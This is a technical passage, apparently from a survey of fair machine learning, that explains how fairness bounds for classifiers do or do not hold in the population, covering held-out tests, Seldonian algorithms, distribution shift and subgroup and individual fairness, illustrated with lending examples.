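| MEPS | 15.1% | 18% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.093 |

On the first three datasets, the bound is lower than the limit computed from the held-out records, even though it uses only the training data. This is an achievement for such a theory, since VC bounds would be useless at these sample sizes. On MEPS, which has the most features, the method failed to find weights with an informative bound.

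A classifier with a low bound may still not be useful. On German credit, the majority vote is hardly more accurate than accepting every applicant. On Adult by race and on German credit, the randomised classifier and the majority vote have identical test results, which suggests that training reduced the mixture to practically a single rule. Choosing the model with the lowest unfairness bound can also favour randomness, because random guessing is perfectly fair between groups. The randomised classifier for COMPAS by gender has a bound of 0.13 and a test gap of only 0.023, but it is wrong 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

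The guarantee for equal opportunity is weaker because it depends on fewer people. In the Adult dataset, only about 1,400 of the 39,000 training records belong to women with high incomes. The bound on the gap in true positive rates by gender is 0.11, while the test value is 0.018.

Bastian and colleagues say their randomised bounds are tighter than the older ones on several datasets. The published table shows the opposite, apparently because two rows are mislabelled. The majority-vote rows are not affected.

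A bank with a limit of γ = 0.10 could therefore certify the Adult classifier on its training data alone. It could only just certify the German one, which it would have no reason to use, and it could not certify the other two. None of these models is a neural network, but the approach isn't confined to simple rules. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated informative PAC-Bayesian bounds on the error rates of randomised neural networks. A fairness bound, however, needs a separate margin for each group, and even a modest KL would make that margin large for a group as small as CelebA's blond men. With 1,400 people and KL = 100, that group's margin alone would be about 0.20.

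## How can the bound be made to hold in the population?

A bank can't ensure a true acceptance gap of at most 0.05 by setting γ = 0.05 on its sample. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that under standard conditions, the probability that the chosen classifier violates the true bound approaches one half as the sample grows. The classifier tends to have a sample gap right at the limit, so its true gap is about equally likely to fall on either side, though any violation gets smaller with more data.

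### Safety margins and held-out tests

The bank could tighten the sample bound by a safety margin that covers every rule in the class, but for rich classes that margin is usually too wide to use. Training on a PAC-Bayesian bound can narrow it, but only for some classifiers. The bank can instead test the finished classifier on records held out of training, because the narrower margins for a fixed classifier apply there.

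The table shows the margins for 95% confidence, and the largest measured gap that would let us conclude, at that confidence, that the true gap is at most 0.05. The last column assumes acceptance rates near 50%.

| How the bank computes the margin | 2,000 people per group | 20,000 people per group | Chance that a rule with a true gap of 0.03 passes, with 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each group separately | margin 0.066, nothing passes | margin 0.021, passes below 0.029 | 43% |
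| McDiarmid, on the difference | margin 0.043, passes below 0.007 | margin 0.014, passes below 0.036 | 90% |
| Normal approximation, rates near 50% | margin 0.031, passes below 0.019 | margin 0.010, passes below 0.040 | 98% |

With 2,000 people per group and separate Hoeffding margins, even a classifier with a measured gap of zero fails. The test is cautious enough to reject good classifiers, and the choice of inequality matters about as much as a severalfold difference in sample size. The margins allow for errors in both directions, but only an error that makes the gap look smaller can hide a breach, so the bank can use slightly smaller, one-sided margins. For 2,000 people per group, these are 0.039 by McDiarmid's inequality and 0.026 by the normal approximation.

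The normal approximation is the tightest of the three, but its 95% confidence level is only approximate, and it can fail badly in small groups. Suppose a classifier breaches the bound by refusing everyone in group a and accepting 6% of group b, and the bank has only 40 held-out people from group b. There is an 8% chance that the classifier accepts none of them. The measured gap and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the classifier passes.

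### Fitting the model on one dataset and the constraint on another

A held-out test can reject a classifier but cannot produce a better one. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues use separate data during training. They extend Woodworth and colleagues' two-stage idea, which relied on the structure of equalised odds, to any constraint on averages.

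Their method is a game like the one in the reductions approach, except that the players use different records:

1. The first player fits the model on the training half. It minimises a weighted sum of the error and smooth substitutes for the constraints.
2. The second player measures the real constraints on the validation half and shifts weight towards those that the model violates.
3. After many rounds, the output is a randomised classifier that mixes the models from different rounds.

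The weights add up to 1, and one of them applies to the error. If the constraints are easy to meet, most of the weight stays on the error.

The theory explains why this reduces overfitting. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the second player may choose only from a finite grid of weights. Each point on the grid leads to one model, which depends on the training half alone. The validation half therefore only selects among a limited list of models, however complex each of them is. With m constraints and n validation records, the validation figures are all within

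B √[(m ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n]

of the population values with probability at least 1−δ. B is the range of one record's contribution to a constraint, B′ is the largest loss and ε is the tolerance of the optimisation. The VC dimension of the model does not appear.

This margin is still wide. An acceptance gap needs two constraints, one for each direction. With 20,000 validation records per group, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 0.063, which is too wide to certify a bound of 0.05. A plain test on 20,000 fresh records per group could certify that bound. The validation half can't serve as those fresh records, because the second player has used it in every round.

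Cotter and colleagues tested simpler versions of the algorithm that the theorems don't cover. They compared training on two separate halves of the records with using all the records for both purposes. Each cell below gives the test error and how far the classifier exceeded its worst constraint, averaged over 100 runs. A negative figure means it met every constraint by some margin.

| Dataset and model | No constraint | One dataset | Two datasets |
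|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 14.2%, 0.300 | 17.3%, 0.022 | 19.9%, −0.008 |
| Business matching, lattice | 15.6%, 0.278 | 22.2%, 0.073 | 22.1%, 0.072 |
| Adult, neural network | 15.6%, 0.075 | 15.6%, 0.011 | 16.9%, 0.005 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35.3%, 0.046 | 35.3%, 0.038 | 37.8%, 0.004 |

The benefit is clearest on COMPAS. The unconstrained network exceeded its limit by only 0.004 on the training data, so a constraint on the same data had almost nothing to correct, and the violation on new people barely fell. A constraint on separate data removed most of that violation. Using separate data made no difference on business matching, a Google task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. That problem has at least 19 constraints, and the algorithm still violated one by 0.04 on the validation half, so it had not solved the problem even before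 it was applied to new data.

Where the method worked, the error was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points higher than with one dataset, probably partly because the model was fitted on half as many records. An average violation near zero doesn't mean that most runs complied, because Cotter and colleagues add no safety margin and individual runs may fall on either side of the limit. Xue and colleagues object that such data-splitting methods don't let users precisely control the probability of a violation.

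### Choosing the probability of compliance

Xue and colleagues offer that control. Their starting point is a margin that depends on the classifier. If gᵢ(h) is record i's contribution to the constraint, so that the bank needs the population average of g to be at most zero, they would like to require

average of gᵢ(h) + z σ(h)/√n ≤ 0,

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of the contributions and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A uniform margin has to suit the most variable rule in the class, whereas this one is small for rules whose gap the sample measures well. But the extra term generally makes the problem non-convex, even if it was convex before.

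The bank can get almost the same margin by requiring the constraint to hold under every weighting of its records that is close to equal. The weights must average 1, and their average squared distance from 1 must be at most z²/n. The least favourable weighting raises or lowers each record's weight in proportion to how far gᵢ is above or below the average. This increases the average of g by zσ/√n, provided no weight has to go below zero. If the original constraint was convex, this one is too, because it is the worst case over many convex constraints.

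With 2,000 people per group and acceptance rates near 50%, the margin is 0.026, so the bank would train with a limit of 0.024 instead of 0.05. With 20,000 per group, the limit would be 0.042. The bank uses the same one-sided normal margins as before, but here it applies them to its training data, with no held-out set.

It can do this because the theorem is about the limit of very large samples. It assumes that the model has a fixed number of parameters, that the population problem has a single best solution, and that the chosen classifier approaches that solution as the data grow. In that limit, the margin only has to cover the sampling error at that solution, not across the rest of the class. The theorem also assumes that the constraint is active, since otherwise the chance of compliance is higher than the user asked for. A network that can memorise its training data is far from meeting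 these conditions, and a correction of 0.026 would not help.

The theory worked well for logistic regression on the Adult dataset. Xue and colleagues limited the gap in acceptance rates between men and women to values from 0.01 to 0.05 and repeated each experiment 100 times. The plain sample constraint held on the test data about half the time. Their own constraints, designed to hold 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the time, did so about that often. Moving from the plain constraint to 95% compliance raised the error rate by about 2%.

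The probability of meeting every constraint falls as more are added. Two unrelated constraints that each hold 95% of the time both hold only about 90% of the time, so the bank has to require a higher probability for each. Xue and colleagues also suggest first solving the problem without margins to see which constraints are active, then adding margins only to those.

### Algorithms that may return nothing

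In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made the held-out test a part of the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if the probability that it returns an unacceptable solution is at most δ. The user supplies the definition of "unacceptable", such as an acceptance gap above 0.05. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

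1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, it looks for an accurate classifier that is also likely to pass the coming test. If the test will use a margin of 0.014, for example, a candidate with a gap of 0.045 is a poor choice.
3. On the second part, it computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

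The guarantee depends only on steps 3 and 4, so the bank may use any training method in step 2, including a neural network. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its test relies on an approximation, such as Student's t-test.

Penalising unfairness instead requires the user to find the right penalty. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, shows in a simulated hiring problem that a penalty half the right size leaves far too much discrimination, while one twice the right size needlessly reduces accuracy. With little data, even a very large penalty can select a model that looks fair on the sample but discriminates in the population.

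The experiments used the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Three ordinary methods for predicting grades from entrance exams overpredicted men's grades on average and underpredicted women's. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. Thomas and colleagues then predicted which students would average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness and with varying amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions, and with enough data they lost little accuracy. An implementation of Agarwal and colleagues' older method violated at least one. This comparison mainly shows the value of testing, because the older method returned a classifier every time and the same safety test could have screened its output too.

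The guarantee is that the algorithm returns an unfair classifier for at most 5% of samples. More than 5% of the classifiers it returns can still be unfair, because for some samples it returns none. If every rule that training can produce has a true gap of 0.08, for example, the algorithm returns a classifier for at most 5% of samples, but all of those classifiers are unfair.

An algorithm that never returns anything also meets the definition. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also requires consistency, meaning that if a fair solution exists, the probability of returning one must approach 1 as the amount of data grows. With moderate amounts of data, the algorithm can still often return nothing. If the second part of the data has 2,000 people per group and the test uses the McDiarmid margin from the table, a classifier with no true gap fails about two times in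 three, compared with about one time in four under the normal approximation. When the classifier fails, the bank has to collect more data or keep its current way of deciding, which may be no fairer.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points to another limit: a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. A bank that buys its credit model could still run the safety test on it, but if the model failed, the bank could not repair it.

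### Testing again on the same records

The procedure in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) stops if a candidate fails the test on held-out records. It doesn't train another candidate and test it on the same records, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck, just as when a bank tries many rules on its training sample.

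A bank that expects to need several attempts can account for them in advance by dividing δ among them. With 20,000 people per group, allowing for 20 tests widens the McDiarmid margin only from 0.014 to 0.018. The correction remains valid even if the bank designs each candidate in response to earlier failures, as long as it learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The bank has then seen only "fail" before each new attempt, so the held-out records don't influence which candidate it tries next.

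Seeing the measured gap after each test requires a much wider margin, because the bank can then steer towards rules that happen to look good on those particular records. If each test can give 50 different answers, 20 tests could lead to about 50¹⁹ different classifiers. A margin that covers them all is 0.062, which is wider than the bound itself. Few banks would exploit the records that thoroughly, and the actual bias might be small, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies unless the bank tests on fresh records.

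### What constrained-learning theory adds

Learning theorists call a class "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if, given enough data, a learner can get within any chosen ε of the lowest possible error with probability at least 1−δ. In 2020, Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro extended this definition to constrained problems by requiring the constraints to hold within ε as well. They proved that any class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, including fairness constraints. But this guarantee allows a gap of up to γ + ε, so a bank that must keep the gap within γ still has to subtract a margin from the bound it trains with.

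Multipliers can miss the best single rule when the problem is not convex, as they missed Rule 2 in the lending example. Chamon and Ribeiro also showed that this difficulty nearly disappears for rich models. Suppose the applicants' features include some fine detail that has nothing to do with repayment, such as the exact second at which they applied. The bank could use that detail to assign four-ninths of applicants to Rule 1 and the rest to Rule 3. This would give the same error and gap as the random mixture that beat Rule 2, without a random draw.

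A class that allows such splicing can reach every average that a mixture can, so its set of achievable errors and gaps is convex. A neural network can only approximate the spliced rules, and the guarantee depends on how closely it does so. The argument also requires that no single combination of features has positive probability. The version of Adult that Cotter and colleagues used does not meet this condition because it has only yes-or-no features.

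These results cover constraints of the form "at most γ". *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends them to exact equalities, such as a gap of zero or an acceptance rate of exactly 60% in every group. The proofs for bounds don't cover equalities, even when written as bounds with γ = 0, because they need some rule that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is impossible for an equality. Replacing the equality with a very narrow band can make the problem numerically unstable, and a wider band can change the solution.

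Barthakur and Chamon instead assume that the class can miss the target slightly in every direction, on the sample and in the population. For an acceptance gap, the class must contain rules that slightly favour group a and rules that slightly favour group b. Cut-offs on a credit score fail this condition if group a's scores are higher throughout the range, because no cut-off favours group b. Under this and some further conditions, they bound the difference between the lowest error achievable in the population and the value computed from the sample. The bound depends on how rich the model is, how much data there is and how demanding the constraints are.

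One of those further conditions requires the functions in the constraints to change gradually with the model's output, but a yes-or-no decision jumps at the cut-off. As stated, the theory therefore covers only average scores or smoothed decisions, and the objections of Lohaus and colleagues to such substitutes apply here too. A finite sample also cannot confirm an exact equality, so a held-out test can show only that the gap is probably within some distance of zero.

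### When the population changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that future applicants come from the same distribution as the sample. If they don't, a classifier that passed its test at 95% confidence may breach the bound as soon as it is used. Which guarantees still hold depends on which part of the distribution changes.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the shares of demographic categories change but everything within each category stays the same. If the categories are the protected groups themselves, the acceptance gap doesn't change, because each group's acceptance rate stays the same. A shift in other categories can change the gap. Suppose a classifier accepts 70% of urban and 50% of rural applicants in group a, and 60% of both in group b. If half of each group is urban, both groups have an acceptance rate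 of 60% and the gap is zero. If the urban share rises to 80% in both groups, group a's rate becomes 66% and the gap becomes 0.06.

A bank that knows the new shares in advance can correct for them. It weights each urban record by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each rural record by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, then runs the safety test on the weighted records. The unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so 2,000 people give only about as much precision as 1,470 would without weights. If the bank knows only a range for each share, the Shifty algorithm computes the upper confidence bound for every mix in the range and uses the highest. With an urban share between 40% and 70%, the true gap in the example is never above 0.04, so the classifier could pass a limit of 0.05 given enough data.

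Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student records and on Adult, where they measured fairness between black and white people after changing the shares of men and women. Existing methods sometimes produced models that were unfair after the shift, while Shifty's models stayed within the limits and, with enough data, were just as accurate. The experiments created the shift by resampling a fixed population, which guarantees that nothing changes within each category. The results therefore support the algorithm but are not evidence that real populations shift in this way.

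**The overall acceptance rate drifts.** Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness itself by what happens when group shares change. Let r_a and r_b be the two groups' acceptance rates, and π the share of group b. The overall acceptance rate is

r_a + π(r_b − r_a),

a straight line in π whose slope is the signed acceptance gap. Demographic parity therefore means that the overall rate is the same whatever the mix of groups.

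They also ask the rate to stay near a chosen target t. Their constraint limits the average squared distance between the rate and t over a range of values of π. That average is the variance of the rate, which reflects the gap, plus the squared distance between the average rate and t. The method trains a logistic regression on each of 30 reweighted versions of the data, then solves a convex problem to find the best weighted average of these models. If the square root of the average squared distance is at most 0.01 for values of π spread evenly from 10% to 90%, then, apart from sampling error, the gap is at most 0.043 and the overall rate is within 0.027 of t throughout that range.

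This guarantee concerns the overall rate. The gap between groups can't change under such a shift, and an ordinary bound on the gap already limits how far the overall rate can move. If the gap is at most 0.05, moving group b's share from 20% to 80% changes the overall rate by at most 0.03. The new constraint adds control over that rate's level. This matters to a bank that has promised to approve a certain share of applicants, but it has no direct bearing on equality between groups.

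On Adult and COMPAS, Taturyan and colleagues' method kept the rate closest to the target in every setting, as expected, since the competing methods don't aim for a target. On COMPAS, it also had a better trade-off between accuracy and the ordinary gap than its main competitors, but on Adult, under demographic parity, it lost more accuracy than they did at low levels of unfairness. The researchers also trained an income classifier on Californian census data and applied it to 11 other states. Their method again stayed closest to the target, though its rate still varied with the racial mix. They attribute this variation to differences between the states that go beyond group shares, and a lender moving into a new region should expect such differences too.

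**Repayment rates change.** In a recession, fewer applicants in a group may be creditworthy, even if the creditworthy ones look the same as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalised odds then carries over exactly, because true and false positive rates are averages over people with a given label. Demographic parity can change. Rule 2 in the lending example accepts 87% of the creditworthy applicants in group b and 10% of the others. If the share who would repay falls from 60% to 40% in group b alone, the group's acceptance rate drops from 56% to 41% and the acceptance gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25, while the gaps in true and false positive rates stay the same.

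*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much unfairness can increase if each group's distribution shifts by no more than a given amount, without assuming a particular cause. Its example is a classifier trained on US state data from 2014, which could become less accurate and less fair when applied to data from 2018. To use such a bound, a bank has to set a numerical limit on changes that haven't happened yet, and it can't get that number from its old sample.

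The bank can keep measuring fairness after it starts to use the classifier. It can measure the acceptance gap quickly, since this needs only the new applicants' groups and the decisions. Equalised odds is more likely to still hold after a recession, but it is much harder to check because it depends on repayment records, which are incomplete and slow to arrive.

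## What changes when there are many groups, or every individual counts?

The guarantees so far mostly compare two groups. A bank may also have to answer for its treatment of older black women or disabled men in rural areas. The number of such intersections doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If these are equally common, a sample of 30,000 applicants has about 29 people in each, and a measured acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Even if a classifier accepted exactly half of every intersection in the population, the most extreme of the 1,024 measured rates would typically be about 30 percentage points away from 50%.

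The large number of groups and their small size are separate problems, and small size increases the amount of data needed much more. The table uses Hoeffding's inequality, with a union bound where a result must hold for many quantities at once.

| What the bank measures to within 0.05, with 95% confidence | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| One rate among all applicants | 738 |
| 1,024 different rates among all applicants | 2,125 |
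| The acceptance rate in one group that makes up 1/1,024 of applicants | 755,000 |
| The acceptance rates in all 1,024 such groups | 2.2 million |

Covering 1,024 rates instead of one only triples the required sample, because the sample grows with the logarithm of the number of rates. Measuring a rate inside a small group multiplies the required sample by 1,024. The bank may also want to cover broader groups, such as black women of any age. If each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, there are 59,049 groups, but the figure in the second row rises only to about 2,900. For an infinite family of groups, the family's VC dimension replaces the logarithm.

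Intersectional groups vary in size, so some are far smaller than the average. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes audits of ordinary ERM models that test every subgroup and correct for the number of tests. On average, the audits found significant violations in about 61 of 221 subgroups on Adult and 0.3 of 31 on COMPAS. A count as low as the one on COMPAS can mean that the gaps are small or that the groups are too small for a gap to be significant. Bootstrap intervals don't solve this problem. Ferrara and colleagues warn that they are unreliable for extremely small samples.

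One remedy is to add a few imaginary people to each group's counts, which steadies the estimates. But according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), when there are many protected attributes, the result depends on how many imaginary people are added and no longer on the data.

### Fairness gerrymandering

The bank could avoid small groups by checking each attribute separately, but this can miss unfairness to groups defined by a combination of attributes, as *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows. Suppose that half of applicants are black and half are white, that half of each group are men, and that the bank accepts every black man and white woman but refuses every black woman and white man. The acceptance rate is then 50% for men, women, black applicants and white applicants, so the gap on each single attribute is zero.

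The bank cannot demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup either. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, and the bank can always define that set afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of groups in advance, such as all combinations of protected attributes. For each group g in the family, they require

(share of applicants in g) × |overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate in g| ≤ γ.

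For false positive rates, the first factor is the share of all applicants who belong to g and would default.

The first factor is what makes the constraint measurable. A group's share multiplied by its acceptance rate is the share of all applicants who belong to g and get a loan. The left-hand side therefore depends only on averages over the whole sample, and nothing in it requires dividing by the size of a small group. To cover every rule and every group at once, the proof considers the sets of people who both belong to g and get a loan. On any given sample, the number of such sets is at most the number of decision patterns the rules can produce times the number of membership patterns the groups can produce. The VC dimensions of the two families, d_H and d_G, therefore roughly add up, and the margin is proportional to

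√[((d_H + d_G) ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n].

This weighting gives small groups less protection. At γ = 0.005, a group's acceptance rate may differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points if the group makes up a tenth of applicants, and by 50 points if it makes up a hundredth. Rule 2 in the lending example accepts 61% of applicants overall. A bank with that overall rate could refuse everyone in a group that made up 0.8% of applicants and still meet the bound. For any one of the 1,024 equally common intersections, the weighted violation can never exceed 0.001, so the bound does not restrict how the bank treats that group.

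Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets the bank ignore small groups, and argue that estimation makes this necessary. Woodworth and colleagues' index counts small groups, but it requires more data as the smallest group shrinks. With a fixed amount of data, the bank can't have a constraint that protects everybody and that it can also check.

**Finding the worst-treated group.** With ten attributes, a computer can check all 59,049 groups. With many more attributes, checking every group takes too long, and Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no fast method works in every case. Their proof shows that auditing is a learning problem, similar to finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes. This is because if a group's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate, membership of that group helps to predict the decisions.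 Such learning is hard in the worst case, but ordinary methods such as regression often do it well.

They use this to extend the game from the reductions approach. In each round, an auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted violation under the mixture of classifiers so far. The learner then trains a new classifier to minimise errors plus penalties for the groups found in earlier rounds. The guarantee has the same slack as before, (1+2ν) divided by the ceiling on the multipliers. The experiments used a ceiling of 10, so the slack is at least 0.1. That is about four times the violation of the unconstrained classifier in their main example, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method worked there.

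### Does gerrymandering happen in practice?

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, compared this algorithm with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method that constrains only one attribute at a time. The single-attribute method left much more subgroup unfairness on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Law School, the two methods gave nearly the same subgroup fairness. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain this exception, because Adult had even fewer and the methods still differed greatly on it.

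On Communities and Crime, a dataset for predicting which US communities have high rates of violent crime, the subgroup method cut the largest weighted violation from 0.026 to below 0.005. The error rose from 12% to 16%. Kearns and colleagues translate 0.026 into a 26-point difference in false positive rates for a group that makes up 10% of the population. It could equally be a difference of about 5 points for half the population, so a regulator can't tell from the weighted violation alone how badly any group fares.

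The auditor may also fail to find the worst group, which would make the classifier look fairer than it is. To check this, they limited the protected attributes to two and searched all 400 subgroups in a grid. In the first round, 61% of the subgroups had a violation above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, no subgroup's violation exceeded 0.0028.

All these figures describe the training data. The datasets had between 396 and 2,053 records, and Kearns and colleagues treated each as if it were the whole population. For Communities and Crime, with 1,994 records, 122 features and 18 protected attributes, the margin formula gives about 0.7 even before its constants are included, which is nearly 30 times the violation they set out to remove. Kearns and colleagues expect fairness to generalise much better than that, but they left testing this to later work. The experiments are good evidence that constraints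 on single attributes can leave subgroups badly treated, but they don't show that the subgroup method would protect the same groups in new data.

### Envy between groups

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of fairness when people want different things, as with advertisements. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah's *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* adapts two ideas from the economics of dividing goods. A classifier is *group envy-free* if members of one group, on average, value their own outcomes at least as much as they would value another group's outcomes. It is *group equitable* if the two groups value their own outcomes equally on average.

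Group envy-freeness and group equitability can differ. Suppose one group wants only job adverts, another wants only travel adverts, and everyone sees travel adverts. Nobody would gain by swapping, so there is no envy, but only the second group is satisfied, so equitability fails. If everyone wants a loan, group equitability and group envy-freeness in both directions are each the same as demographic parity. Restricting the comparison to people with the same label gives equal opportunity and equalised odds.

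Hossain and colleagues prove that both properties generalise even with exponentially many pairs of groups. They arrange the sample in random pairs of people. To measure every violation to within ε, they need a class that is not too rich and at least

512 ln(8K/δ) / ε²

pairs of people, where K is the number of pairs of groups. At ε = δ = 0.05, one pair of groups requires about 2.1 million applicants. All 1,047,552 ordered pairs of the 1,024 intersections require 7.8 million, which is less than four times as many.

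But this theorem weights violations too, and more severely than subgroup fairness does, because it averages over all random pairs of people, including those who belong to neither group. If two groups each make up a tenth of applicants, only one random pair in a hundred has its first member in one group and its second in the other. The weighted violation is then at most 0.01, so measuring it to within 0.05 isn't precise enough to be useful. For two of the 1,024 intersections, the maximum is about one in a million. The logarithm of K helps with the number of comparisons, but not with the size of the groups.

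### One constraint for each person

A guarantee about a group's average gives little protection to any one member, however fine the groups are. Setting a separate constraint for each person is difficult when there is only one decision about them, because a fixed classifier is either right or wrong about a particular applicant, so that person's error rate is 0 or 1. Generalised entropy also covers individuals, but it doesn't limit the harm to any particular person.

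Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, consider people who face many decisions, such as internet users who see many adverts or students who apply to several schools. A person's error rate is the share of these decisions that the classifiers get wrong. The classifiers meet the standard if the error rates of all but a share β of people are within ε of a common value. The standard does not require any particular decision to be correct, and it counts all errors equally, so wrongly refusing someone a mortgage counts the same as wrongly refusing them a store card.

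For training, the bank needs a sample of n people and their labels on m tasks. There are n constraints, one for each person, and the algorithm is again a game:

1. The auditor gives each person a weight, which rises if that person's error rate is too high and falls if it is too low.
2. The learner trains one classifier for each task, and uses the same weights for all of them.
3. The auditor updates the weights on a batch of tasks that it has not used before.
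4. After many rounds, the classifiers for each task are averaged into a randomised classifier.

The method can handle a new task by reusing the weights. The bank collects labels for the original n people on that task, trains one classifier with each round's weights, and mixes the resulting classifiers, without having to solve the fairness problem again.

The guarantee has to hold for both new people and new tasks. For new people, the proof uses uniform convergence, and n must grow in proportion to md/(ε²β²), where d is the VC dimension of the class and m is the number of classifiers to learn. For new tasks, the argument is simpler because the batches are fresh, so the weights in each round don't depend on the batch that the auditor is about to use. The number of tasks, m, has to grow only with the logarithm of n, though also with 1/ε⁴. Because m depends only weakly on n, the bank can satisfy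 both conditions. With high probability, all but a share 2β of new people then have error rates across new tasks that are within 6ε of the common value.

With 50 tasks, 20 features and ε = β = 0.05, the first condition requires about 170 million people, even ignoring its constants and logarithms. With 200 people and an optimisation tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would run for about 22 million rounds. Each round needs new tasks, so the algorithm would also need at least 22 million tasks.

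Kearns and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 tasks and 1,000 rounds, using 200 neighbourhoods in place of people, and they say their guarantees are vacuous at that size. They tested the trained models on 200 other neighbourhoods and 25 other tasks. Error and unfairness were both higher than in training, but the ranking of the models by fairness stayed the same, so a user could use the training figures to choose between them. Part of the extra unfairness may be noise. If everyone's true error rate were 20%, a rate measured on 25 independent tasks would have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, and people would appear unequal by chance.

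### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork and colleagues' requirement that similar people receive similar treatment depends on someone first specifying a distance between any two applicants, which is small if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. Writing h(x) for the probability that the bank accepts applicant x, the requirement is

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ distance(x, x′) for every pair.

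Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, point out that a classifier can meet this requirement on a sample but not in the population. It can discriminate against a very small set of people and still meet the requirement perfectly on the sample if none of them is in it.

They therefore allow exceptions. A pair counts as a violation if the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by more than a small slack, and the unfairness index is the probability that a random pair is a violation. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.05 and the slack is 0.02. If the bank accepts one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6, the pair is a violation.

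This index is an average, so it generalises. Pairs that share a person are not independent, so Rothblum and Yona put each person in only one pair. A sample of 30,000 gives 15,000 independent pairs, and for one fixed classifier Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.011. To cover a whole class of classifiers, they replace the abrupt jump that occurs when a pair becomes a violation with a steep ramp. The ramp makes the proof work but adds to the slack. A steeper ramp adds less slack but needs more data. The sample size is proportional to 1/(ε₁²ε₂²), where ε₁ is the margin on the share of violations and ε₂ is the extra slack, so halving both requires 16 times as many people.

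Unlike subgroup fairness, this approach doesn't require a list of groups. It gives some protection to every large enough group, including those nobody thought to name, but small groups can still go unprotected. If 1% of people are treated unfairly compared with everyone else, the affected pairs make up just under 2% of random pairs, so a bound of γ = 0.02 permits it.

**Why the exceptions also help computation.** Rothblum and Yona construct a case where a simple rule is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, but no fast algorithm that guarantees perfect fairness can do much better than guessing. They use two distance measures that no fast algorithm can tell apart, under a standard assumption in cryptography. Under the first, everybody is far from everybody else, so any rule is fair. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite label, so a fair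 rule must treat the two alike and be wrong about half the time. Because a fast algorithm can't tell which measure it has been given, it can guarantee perfect fairness only by meeting the stricter requirement in both cases. Rothblum and Yona admit that these distances are contrived, and a distance that a regulator would choose may not cause this difficulty.

Fast algorithms exist for linear and logistic models if some pairs of individuals are allowed to violate the fairness limit, meaning that their predictions differ by more than the distance between them. For linear models, the algorithm limits the average excess over this distance, which is a convex constraint. To ensure that at most 10% of pairs exceed their distance by more than 0.1, it keeps the average excess below 0.01. This is stricter than necessary. If 2% of pairs exceed their distance by 0.6 and the rest don't exceed it at all,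 the average excess is 0.012, so the algorithm rejects the classifier even though it meets the original 10% bound.

The bank still needs a source for the distance. If it uses its own credit score and that score undervalues one group, people with similar scores will not necessarily be similar, and the bank will not discover the problem however much data it collects.

### Multicalibration

Some guarantees for many groups concern accuracy within each group and do not require groups to fare equally. A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the applicants it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a chosen family. The usual error measure takes the gap between each predicted probability and the actual repayment rate among the group's applicants who received it, weights the gap by those applicants' share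 of all applicants, and adds up the results. The error is the largest total for any group. Because of the weighting, small groups again have little effect on the error.

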